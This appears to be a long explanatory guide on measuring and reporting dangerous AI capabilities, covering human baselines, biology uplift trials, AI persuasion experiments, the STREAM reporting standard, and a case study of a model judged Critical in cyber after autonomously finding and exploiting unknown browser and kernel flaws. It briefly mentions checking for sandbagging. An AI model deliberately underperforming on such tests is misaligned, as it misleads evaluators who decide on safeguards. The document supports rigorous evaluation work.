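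Pay affects how hard people try. For METR's time-horizon measurements, Kwa and colleagues used professionals who worked in the same software environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. The researchers kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. They excluded failures, attempts on tasks outside their set, and those with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

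Leaving out people's failed attempts can make a task look shorter than it is. If one professional finishes in two hours and two others give up after ten, the task counts as two hours long. *Think Fast* (2026) explains that when nobody succeeds, METR uses the task creator's forecast. A time horizon that depends on the hardest tasks may therefore be based partly on forecasts rather than measured times.

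*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part in a baseline, what qualifications they had and how the evaluators recruited them. Developers should also report any differences between the human and model tests. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why, offer another point of comparison (such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models) and justify that choice.

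### How an uplift trial works

"Uplift" doesn't always refer to an experiment on people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next. Readers of a system card that reports uplift should check that people took part in the evaluation.

The participants should resemble the actor in the threat model. To study the hospital attack, evaluators might recruit people with basic computing skills and no experience of hacking. They then randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. If participants could choose, the most motivated or skilled might choose the model, and evaluators couldn't tell whether their success came from the model or from their own motivation or skill.

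The control group should have whatever the actor would have without the model, which for most threats means the ordinary internet. But search engines now include AI answers, and participants may secretly use a chatbot. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 30% succeed with one. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses a model, its success rate rises to 14%, and the measured effect shrinks from 20 points to 16. Researchers can block AI sites and monitor use, but participants will still know which group they are in. People who expect a model to help may try harder, and those without one may give up sooner.

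The measured outcome should be as close to the feared harm as safety allows, and the people who assess it shouldn't know which group produced it. Speed is easier to measure than success but may not be what matters. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers and worked faster with AI agents. The researchers had no independently verified answers, so they couldn't tell whether the reproductions were correct.

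Trials also need enough time for people to learn and to recover from mistakes, but models change while a trial runs. Keeping one version throughout makes the result easier to interpret, though adding new versions is closer to real life. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies. Their paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, describes emerging remedies, including shared libraries of tasks and evaluation software that tracks versions. These may shorten preparation, but not the time it takes to grow cells in an experiment. METR points out that a rigorous trial can take many weeks, while a company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

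### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person trial mentioned in earlier sections, which is the largest public test of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited people around Boston with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. All had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

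The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory from June to August 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received hourly pay, with a bonus for completing the work. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus formed the core sequence, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. Participants with models could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content. The internet group's devices blocked AI tools, though four of its members reported using them occasionally.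 The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), who had no models. Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

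With so few successes, only a very large effect would have been statistically significant. If five people in the internet group succeeded, at least 13 in the model group would have had to succeed to meet the trial's standard, a rate about 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the work proved much harder than they expected. They estimate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

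A later trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% by the same standard. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard for new claims (p < 0.005 instead of 0.05), which would require at least 470 people in each group. The stricter standard reduces the risk of reporting an effect that isn't there. But missing a real effect is the greater risk when a developer is deciding whether a model needs safeguards, so the interval around the estimate is a better guide than whether the result is statistically significant.

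The model group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 53 of 77 people in the model group succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 in the other group (55.3%). A difference that large in the models' favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Participants with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of them, more people succeeded in the model group than in the other group.

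Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit is the same as in the earlier interval by coincidence. They estimated an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

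The best estimate is a moderate benefit, with too much uncertainty to conclude either "no uplift" or "large uplift". The interval includes a doubling, which would matter to anyone worried about novices with pathogens. It also includes no effect and somewhat worse performance with the model, and the one result that the researchers had chosen in advance as decisive pointed slightly toward worse performance. The combined estimate does count against very large effects, because many more people in the model group should have succeeded if the true multiplier had been five or ten.

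*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating such results. For this trial, the statement would read roughly: "Over eight weeks in a Boston-area laboratory, giving novices access to mid-2025 models multiplied their rate of completing three core tasks by an estimated 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with internet access alone." Claims about other people, models or tasks need more evidence.

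### Why high scores didn't become finished work

Some models of the same period outscored most virologists on written tests, yet they made surprisingly little visible difference in the laboratory. The usual explanation is that laboratory work requires hands-on skill, which written tests don't measure. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

But the pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation well. Growing cells depends heavily on technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, yet the models seemed to help most there. Participants had more trouble getting help with assembling DNA, which requires choosing the right fragments and reagents before any hands-on work begins. The models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Some of the shortfall therefore came from the models' errors on problems that the written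 tests may not have covered.

The participants may also have used the models badly. Experts write the questions in biology tests, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence either way, since people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

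The participants had the same generation of models that did so well on the written tests, so the models' age can't explain the gap. But newer models might give more help. METR counted four frontier model launches during the trial alone, and participants could use some of the new models only in the final weeks. Users have probably also become more skilled since then.

The simplest explanation for the gap is low statistical power. The trial may have missed a real benefit, as the results on the smaller steps suggest, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The evidence doesn't identify a single cause, because Hong and colleagues didn't vary users' skill, the models or the amount of hands-on work separately.

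The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But participants had at most 156 hours and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for advice, which a determined group could do. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, and it advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

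### Trials on computers and on paper

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices worked only on computers. The study used eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and longer problems that required programming. Novices could use several models together and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert baselines, novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet.

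The 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds rather than scores, because the largest gain on any single test was only about fourfold. If so, a novice who would get 10% of answers right without a model would get about 32% right with one, and a novice who would get 30% right without a model would get about 64%.

The trial was small. Ten people without a scientific background did all the multiple-choice and written tasks, alternating in a fixed order between working with and without models. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, mostly did one longer task each. Some participants found questions from two of the public tests online. These weaknesses make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

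Models working alone often scored higher than novices with models. A novice who copied the model's answers would have matched its score, so some participants must have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. This supports the view that users' lack of skill held back the laboratory group too. An uplift trial with inexperienced users therefore doesn't show how much a more skilled user could get from the same model. Evaluators can learn more by testing the people alone, the model alone and the two together on the same tasks.

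Developers have mostly studied planning. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic ran trials in which novices worked on acquiring biological weapons with the help of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. The models gave notable help, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also report that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants. With five people in each group, a result of four successes against one would occur about 10% of the time even if the model made no difference. Grading plans gives more information than recording only success or failure, but a good plan doesn't show that the participant could build the weapon.

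*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that uplift studies measure success at many points and record how people use the AI system, rather than try to settle a single yes-or-no question. In the paper's own study, the AI invented details about the laboratory equipment and badly confused the volunteers, which a completion rate would hide. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs an estimate of the size of the effect, which a handful of volunteers can't provide. Hong and colleagues' 22 steps are a good compromise, because they show where people got stuck and can also be analyzed statistically.

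### Persuasion

Researchers can ethically test whether a model changes people's minds about a policy, whereas they can't let people build a dangerous virus to see whether a model helps. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

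The researchers made an unusual effort to give the human participants a fair chance. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
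| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | Prompt telling it to provide information | About 13 |

The choice of baseline changes the AI's lead from about eight points to between three and four. When Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The AI's advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation, whether or not they are accurate. The restricted comparison helps explain this advantage, but the unrestricted one is the right one for judging the danger because a campaign using AI wouldn't slow it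 down.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

These experiments are baselines, because the AI replaced the human persuader instead of assisting one. But they measure the effect on real people, so evaluators don't have to assume that a written test predicts it. Evaluators still have to judge whether the effect would last and carry over to larger decisions. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision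 about donating. The participants were also paid to chat by text with a stranger, and many voters would leave such a conversation if they weren't paid.

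## Write the report

To judge whether a model's score of 56% on a virology test is worrying, a reader needs to know how experts did, how many questions the model refused, and what score the developer would have found alarming. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets out 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose. For each criterion, a reviewer gives the report one point, half a point or nothing.

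The criteria measure the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could get full marks for fully describing a badly chosen test. A high grade means that outsiders have enough information to find mistakes, not that the model is safe or that the conclusion is right. The first version of the standard covers benchmarks, so meeting it isn't sufficient for a report on expert red-teaming or an uplift trial. The information also has to appear in the developer's own report, because readers may never see a separate paper about the test.

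### The details a reader needs

The criteria fall into six groups. The first, threat relevance, connects the test to a threat model. The developer names the actor, the route to harm and the ability being tested, and gives a sample question. It also states which scores would rule the capability in or out, and whether it chose them before running the test. Without these details, a reader may assume that a pass and a fail are equally informative. One of STREAM's invented examples uses a multiple-choice test that is probably much easier than real laboratory work. A score below 60%, which is the level of a science undergraduate, is therefore strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, but a score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that it has the skill.

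Test construction covers the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answers, and who or what marked them. Readers need these details to tell whether two scores come from the same test. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 41.4% on ProtocolQA, using 108 questions that OpenAI had changed from multiple choice to short answer. That score isn't comparable with one on the original test. A lenient grader can make a model look more capable than it is, so the developer also reports how the answers were marked. If experts marked them, the developer says how many took part, whether they knew who had written each answer, and how often they agreed. If a model marked them, the developer names that model and says whether anyone checked its marks.

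For elicitation, the developer states the model version, the safeguards in force, the prompts, the tools and the limits on computing, so that readers don't mistake a refusal or a poor setup for inability. Scores with similar names can also be calculated differently. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.3%. OpenAI also gives a "refusal-adjusted" score of 90%, which counts every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct. SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" scores, in the same system card, leave refused questions out. If Astra declined 16 questions, as OpenAI's two scores suggest, SecureBio's method would give 38/44, or 86%. The unadjusted score is below the 80% pass mark and both adjusted scores are above it, so a reader needs to know which method was used.

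Under the performance criteria, a report should give average and best scores, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under other test conditions. These details keep readers from mistaking a typical result for the model's limit, or a lucky result for a typical one. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% with the standard setup and 63.7% with a better scaffold, more compute and the best of five attempts. If the pass mark were 60%, a developer could truthfully report either result alone, and readers would think the model had failed or passed depending on which one they saw.

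A baseline helps readers interpret a score. Astra scored 55.8% on 322 virology questions, which might look mediocre without knowing that the 36 virologists who provided the baseline averaged 22.1%. The developer should report who took part, how much time and what resources they had, and what encouraged them to try hard. Otherwise, a model described as better than experts may only have beaten experts who were rushed. A developer without a human baseline may compare its model with a stronger model, but if every developer does this, the comparison models keep improving and an alarming level of ability can come to seem normal.

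Under the interpretation criteria, developers should explain how they got from the scores to their conclusion. They should say which evidence mattered most, what results would have changed their minds, and whether they registered those results beforehand with a credible outside party. Otherwise, readers may assume that the conclusion followed from the scores alone. Developers should also report any notable disagreements and how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, which has sometimes been only hours or days. Finally, they should predict how much the model's performance might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if they plan to publish its weights. Without this prediction, readers may assume that a conclusion reached in September still holds the following March.

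### Five possible conclusions

A report can draw five main conclusions about a dangerous capability, and each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Capability shown | A genuine success on a task that requires the ability, with the conditions described. A claim about how often the model succeeds also needs repeated runs. |
| Threshold reached | Evidence for every part of the threshold's definition, including the actor, the target and the amount of human help. |
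| Cannot be ruled out | A stated reason for doubt, such as a score above the rule-out mark, many refusals or an untested route to the harm. |
| Not found under these conditions | Failures that remain after checks for faults, refusals and sandbagging, with an upper bound on the success rate. |
| Ruled out | The same failures, plus good grounds to believe that the actor needs the tested ability and couldn't get more from the model than the evaluators did. |

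A developer can report that it did not find a capability, or claim to have ruled it out, on the basis of identical scores. The two conclusions differ in the argument about proxy tasks and elicitation, so a developer that claims to have ruled a capability out should publish that argument.

When a developer writes that a capability "cannot be ruled out", it is describing its evidence, which could be that the model passed nearly every test or that it has barely been tested. The developer should give its reason so that readers can tell which, and ideally a rough probability. It should also separate its findings from its decisions. "We are treating the model as High" is a decision about safeguards, and a developer can make it without believing that the model has reached the threshold.

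### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI reached this conclusion after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It gave no scores and called the evaluations preliminary, but it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

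The announcement closely follows the first of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical in cybersecurity, which requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention.

The automated tests supported only part of this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known browser-engine flaws described earlier. But the benchmark gives the model a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so it tests how well the model can exploit flaws, not whether the model can discover them. OpenAI also suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control of the program.

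OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate test based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, while Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in that test were previously unknown. These results are good evidence that Astra can discover flaws as well as exploit them, but they don't show that it can defeat many well-defended systems.

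The expert-led tests came closest to the definition. Astra worked on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, with internet access and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra produced a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

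The first browser result shows why reports should state the exact test conditions. Without the experts' check, OpenAI could have reported a successful attack on a fully protected browser 12 hours before it had one. The experts gave Astra no technical help. Asking it to try again could be considered a form of human intervention, but an attacker could easily make the same request.

It is harder to tell whether these results cover "many" hardened systems. Irregular separately tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and its successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, which may explain some of the difference in results,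 but nobody has published a direct comparison.

The evidence shows that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in at least some hardened software without expert guidance. OpenAI used judgement to generalise from a browser and a kernel to "many" systems. It doesn't report how many targets its experts tried or how often Astra failed, which would have helped readers assess that judgement. Calling the model Critical was still reasonable, because withholding strong safeguards from a model that needs them is more dangerous than applying them to one that doesn't.

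### The same model in biology

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry, but not as Critical. For the High threshold, which concerns help for novices, it used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and compared Astra's scores with experts' scores.

| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
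| ProtocolQA, short answers | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed two tests whichever score we use, and it passed the test of practical knowledge only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The test it failed uses well-known published protocols, while TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished ones. It is odd that Astra beat strong experts on unpublished protocols but lost to strong experts on published ones, though different experts set the two pass marks. OpenAI calls its decision to treat Astra as High precautionary, which in the terms used above means that it couldn't rule High out. It says that laboratory uplift studies might change the decision.

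The main concern for Critical is whether the model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat. OpenAI gave Astra four prediction tasks in biological design, such as predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four. On the protein task, its best score was 0.40, compared with a pass mark of 0.60 and a perfect score of 1. OpenAI also ran at least three of the tasks on a helpful-only version, so refusals are unlikely to explain the failures.

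Experts influenced this decision mainly through the pass marks. OpenAI set the marks for three of the four tasks partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it describes them as preliminary and difficult to set. After that, the result depended largely on the scores. In cyber, by contrast, experts observed successful attacks and then had to judge whether those attacks met a broad definition.

The biology scores support the conclusion "not found under these conditions". To rule out Critical ability, OpenAI would have to show that anyone developing a new threat needs the skills these four tasks test. It says only that low performance on the protein task may indicate limited Critical ability, and it names creative ideation as another possible bottleneck. SecureBio's test of whether models can evade DNA-order screening, which was not one of the four tasks, gave one warning sign. The helpful-only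 version produced the first answer to earn full credit on both criteria, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer would work efficiently and reliably in practice.

### Rewrite the overbroad sentence

Suppose evaluators test a model on the hospital scenario. They build 20 simulated hospital networks and run the model three times on each, and it never locks the patient records. A draft report says: "The model cannot carry out a ransomware attack on a hospital." A supported version would be longer:

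"In September 2026 we tested a helpful-only version of the model, with all filters off, on 20 simulated hospital networks with standard security software. On harmless tasks, this version performed as well as the one we plan to release. The model had common hacking tools and up to 50 million tokens per run, and our engineers spent four weeks improving its setup using other networks. The model did not lock the patient records in any of 60 runs (three per network). If these networks are a fair sample, its success rate on similar ones is probably below 14% (one-sided 95% bound). We did not test networks that security staff were watching, or attackers who train the model further."

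The 14% figure is based on one independent failure per network (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Treating all 60 runs as independent would have given 5%, which is misleadingly low. A success rate that could be as high as 14% is enough to concern a hospital, and there was no sign of it in the original sentence.

If a summary has room for only one sentence, the evaluators could write, "The model did not complete a ransomware attack on any of 20 simulated hospital networks, but we cannot rule out success on up to about one in seven similar networks."

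### When one model stands for all of AI

Academic papers often make the same mistake on a larger scale, by testing one model and drawing a conclusion about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of these, it could compare the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time. The comparison used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

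The median paper tested models that were 10.45 index points behind the best available. This lag is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and has been growing by about four points a year. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Of the papers available in full, 18.4% gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may be too late, or researchers who report dates may be more likely to test recent models.

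Besides using old models, studies often leave out how the models were set up. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical study that finds GPT-4o mini does badly at diagnosis without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. Small handicaps can also compound. If nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, only 63% remains (0.95^9). In practice, a strong setting can partly make up for a weak one.

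A paper's result can be correct even when the gap is large. The best available model might have failed the same test, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments. They criticize generalizing from one model's failure to AI as a whole. Anyone who cites such a paper as evidence that AI poses little danger should first check which model it tested, when, and with what settings.

### Records that others can compare

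Even well-written reports are hard to compare if every developer uses a different format. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines published results, test settings and benchmark descriptions in a common record. The record gives the full path for each score, from the benchmark family down to the exact subset and scoring rule. For example, the path shows that a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a smaller test.

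They applied this system to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no independent score to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% limit in 51.9% of cases. Some of the missing details may be in the original publications but not in the database. The figures cover benchmarks in general, so reports on dangerous capabilities may be better or worse.

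Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a short summary with a similar name. It has a place for risk assessments by outsiders, with the evaluator's name and a link to the report. They also want developers to provide a way to challenge a claim, publish deadlines for responding, and correct confirmed errors. OpenAI's change log for the Astra system card includes a correction dated 22 September, which revised Astra's scores on a set of medical conversations because OpenAI had configured the original test incorrectly. A dated note like this lets anyone who quoted the old scores see that they have changed.

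### Details withheld for security

Some details would help an attacker. OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of the browser and operating system that Astra attacked, and how the exploits worked, because other users' systems might still have had the same flaws. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer doesn't lose marks for leaving out such information if it gives the details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that party's statement about them (an attestation).

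Developers can often redact only part of a question. In one of STREAM's examples, the pathogen and the laboratory steps are blacked out, but readers can still see the kind of task, the rough length of the answer, and the question's difficulty, which is about average.

An attestation is useful only if it is specific. Readers can't tell from "We shared our results with outside experts" whether the experts agreed. For Astra's browser attack, an outside party could confirm that the target was the official release with its normal protections, that the flaws were previously unknown, and that the logs contain no technical hints from staff. It could also state how many other targets Astra failed to break, without naming them.

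The outside party also needs enough access to check these things. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. The developer could redact sensitive information from the evaluators' report, but could not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. METR and Redwood Research had a limited version of this access when they spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, so they could confirm only part of what had happened.

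### Legal duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act now requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk, as Dhar and colleagues note. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must also have qualified, independent outsiders conduct model evaluations.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. According to Charnock and colleagues, these developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. The auditor can find that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but won't necessarily find that a test was too easy or that the published conclusion went beyond the results. Readers therefore still need the details of the tests.

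## Judge a published report

Readers of a system card usually can't repeat its tests, but they can check whether the published results support the conclusion. A useful way to do this has five steps:

1. Find the claim. It is often a single sentence near the start, mixed with a decision about safeguards. Separate out the part about what the model can or can't do.
2. Trace the claim to its tests. Note which results the developer relied on and which it published only for information.
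3. Look for missing conditions, such as the model version, the refusals, the tools, the number of attempts and the experience of the people in the comparison.
4. Ask what result would have changed the conclusion. If no plausible score would have changed it, the test did nothing to support it.
5. Look for outside measurements of the same model, and for corrections that the developer published later.

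### An audit of three reports

Reed and colleagues did a version of this systematically, checking three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took one report per company, only from companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks and had published enough to compare. Some other companies had released no report for their flagship models, so these three were among the most detailed of the time.

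The researchers scored each chemical or biological question set separately and left out red-teaming and uplift trials. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored each one independently. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies to object. At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to one test, because some are alternatives. For instance, a test marked by people doesn't need details of a model grader.

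| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench questions (highest count in the report) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge questions (highest count in the report) | 5 of 19 |

The three companies could have improved their reports a lot by borrowing from each other. A developer that copied the best practice for each criterion from the three reports would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and fully met eight. On virology, for example, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

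None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They included no sample questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of the results that would have overturned the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for many individual tests, but it didn't explain how the combined results would have led to a different decision.

A report can leave out the most important fact about a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed readers that it had improved. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model, because the experts took a harder format of the virology test than the model did. Even so, a reader who learns that a model roughly matches experts will want to know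 why the developer considers it safe.

The audit covers only three reports, one area of risk and a few months. Reed and colleagues helped to write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently. STREAM didn't exist when the companies published these reports. A company with a low count may have done careful elicitation but left out the details to protect commercial secrets or avoid helping attackers.

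### Results without an argument

Stein-Perlman makes a stronger charge in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. He argues that even the results the companies published often don't support their conclusions, mainly because the companies don't explain how they drew those conclusions from the results.

His best examples are in biology. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but hadn't reached that point. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat the experts on three of the four biology tests, and OpenAI called the fourth nearly saturated, but it didn't explain what the model still lacked. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for strong safeguards and repeatedly pointed out that it was weaker than Claude Opus 4. But Opus 4 might have been well over the threshold, in which case a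 weaker model could be over it too.

Anthropic's cyber results had a similar gap. Its earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had passed the tests on two of three simulated networks. For Opus 4, Anthropic reported only "generally higher performance" on all three and concluded that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. Without the new scores, a reader can't tell how close Opus 4 came to passing all three.

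Reading a developer's previous report also helps. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that one set of biology questions was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's report on Claude 4 didn't repeat or mention this warning.

Stein-Perlman doesn't claim that these models were dangerous, and he accepts that Google DeepMind's low cyber scores suggested safety. He also says he cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation, including the RE-Bench and Meta cases described earlier, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

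One reader who replied to him defended the companies' high bar for calling a model dangerous. The reader argued that real projects require memory and learning over long periods, which the tests leave out, so a high score may mean little in practice. The 153-person laboratory trial later gave this view some support, but the defence would have been better if the companies had made it themselves, with evidence, in 2025. The reader also criticised Anthropic for not explaining its reasoning and couldn't see why it treated one of the two Claude 4 models as possibly dangerous and the other as safe.

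### Have reports improved?

OpenAI's 2026 reports answer some of these criticisms. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published pass marks, expert scores and two ways of counting refusals. It also keeps a change log. In an entry dated 9 September 2026, it added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Another correction involved a missing condition that no reader could have worked out from the score. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that on 30 October OpenAI lowered one of Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2%. SecureBio had run the test with web search on, while the comparison models had been tested without it.

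On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions, so comparing the two gives readers an unusual chance to check how well OpenAI's scoring handles refusals. The scores below are from the 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, which has a pass mark of 80%.

| Model | Share of questions refused | Score with refusals counted as wrong | Score with refusals counted as correct |
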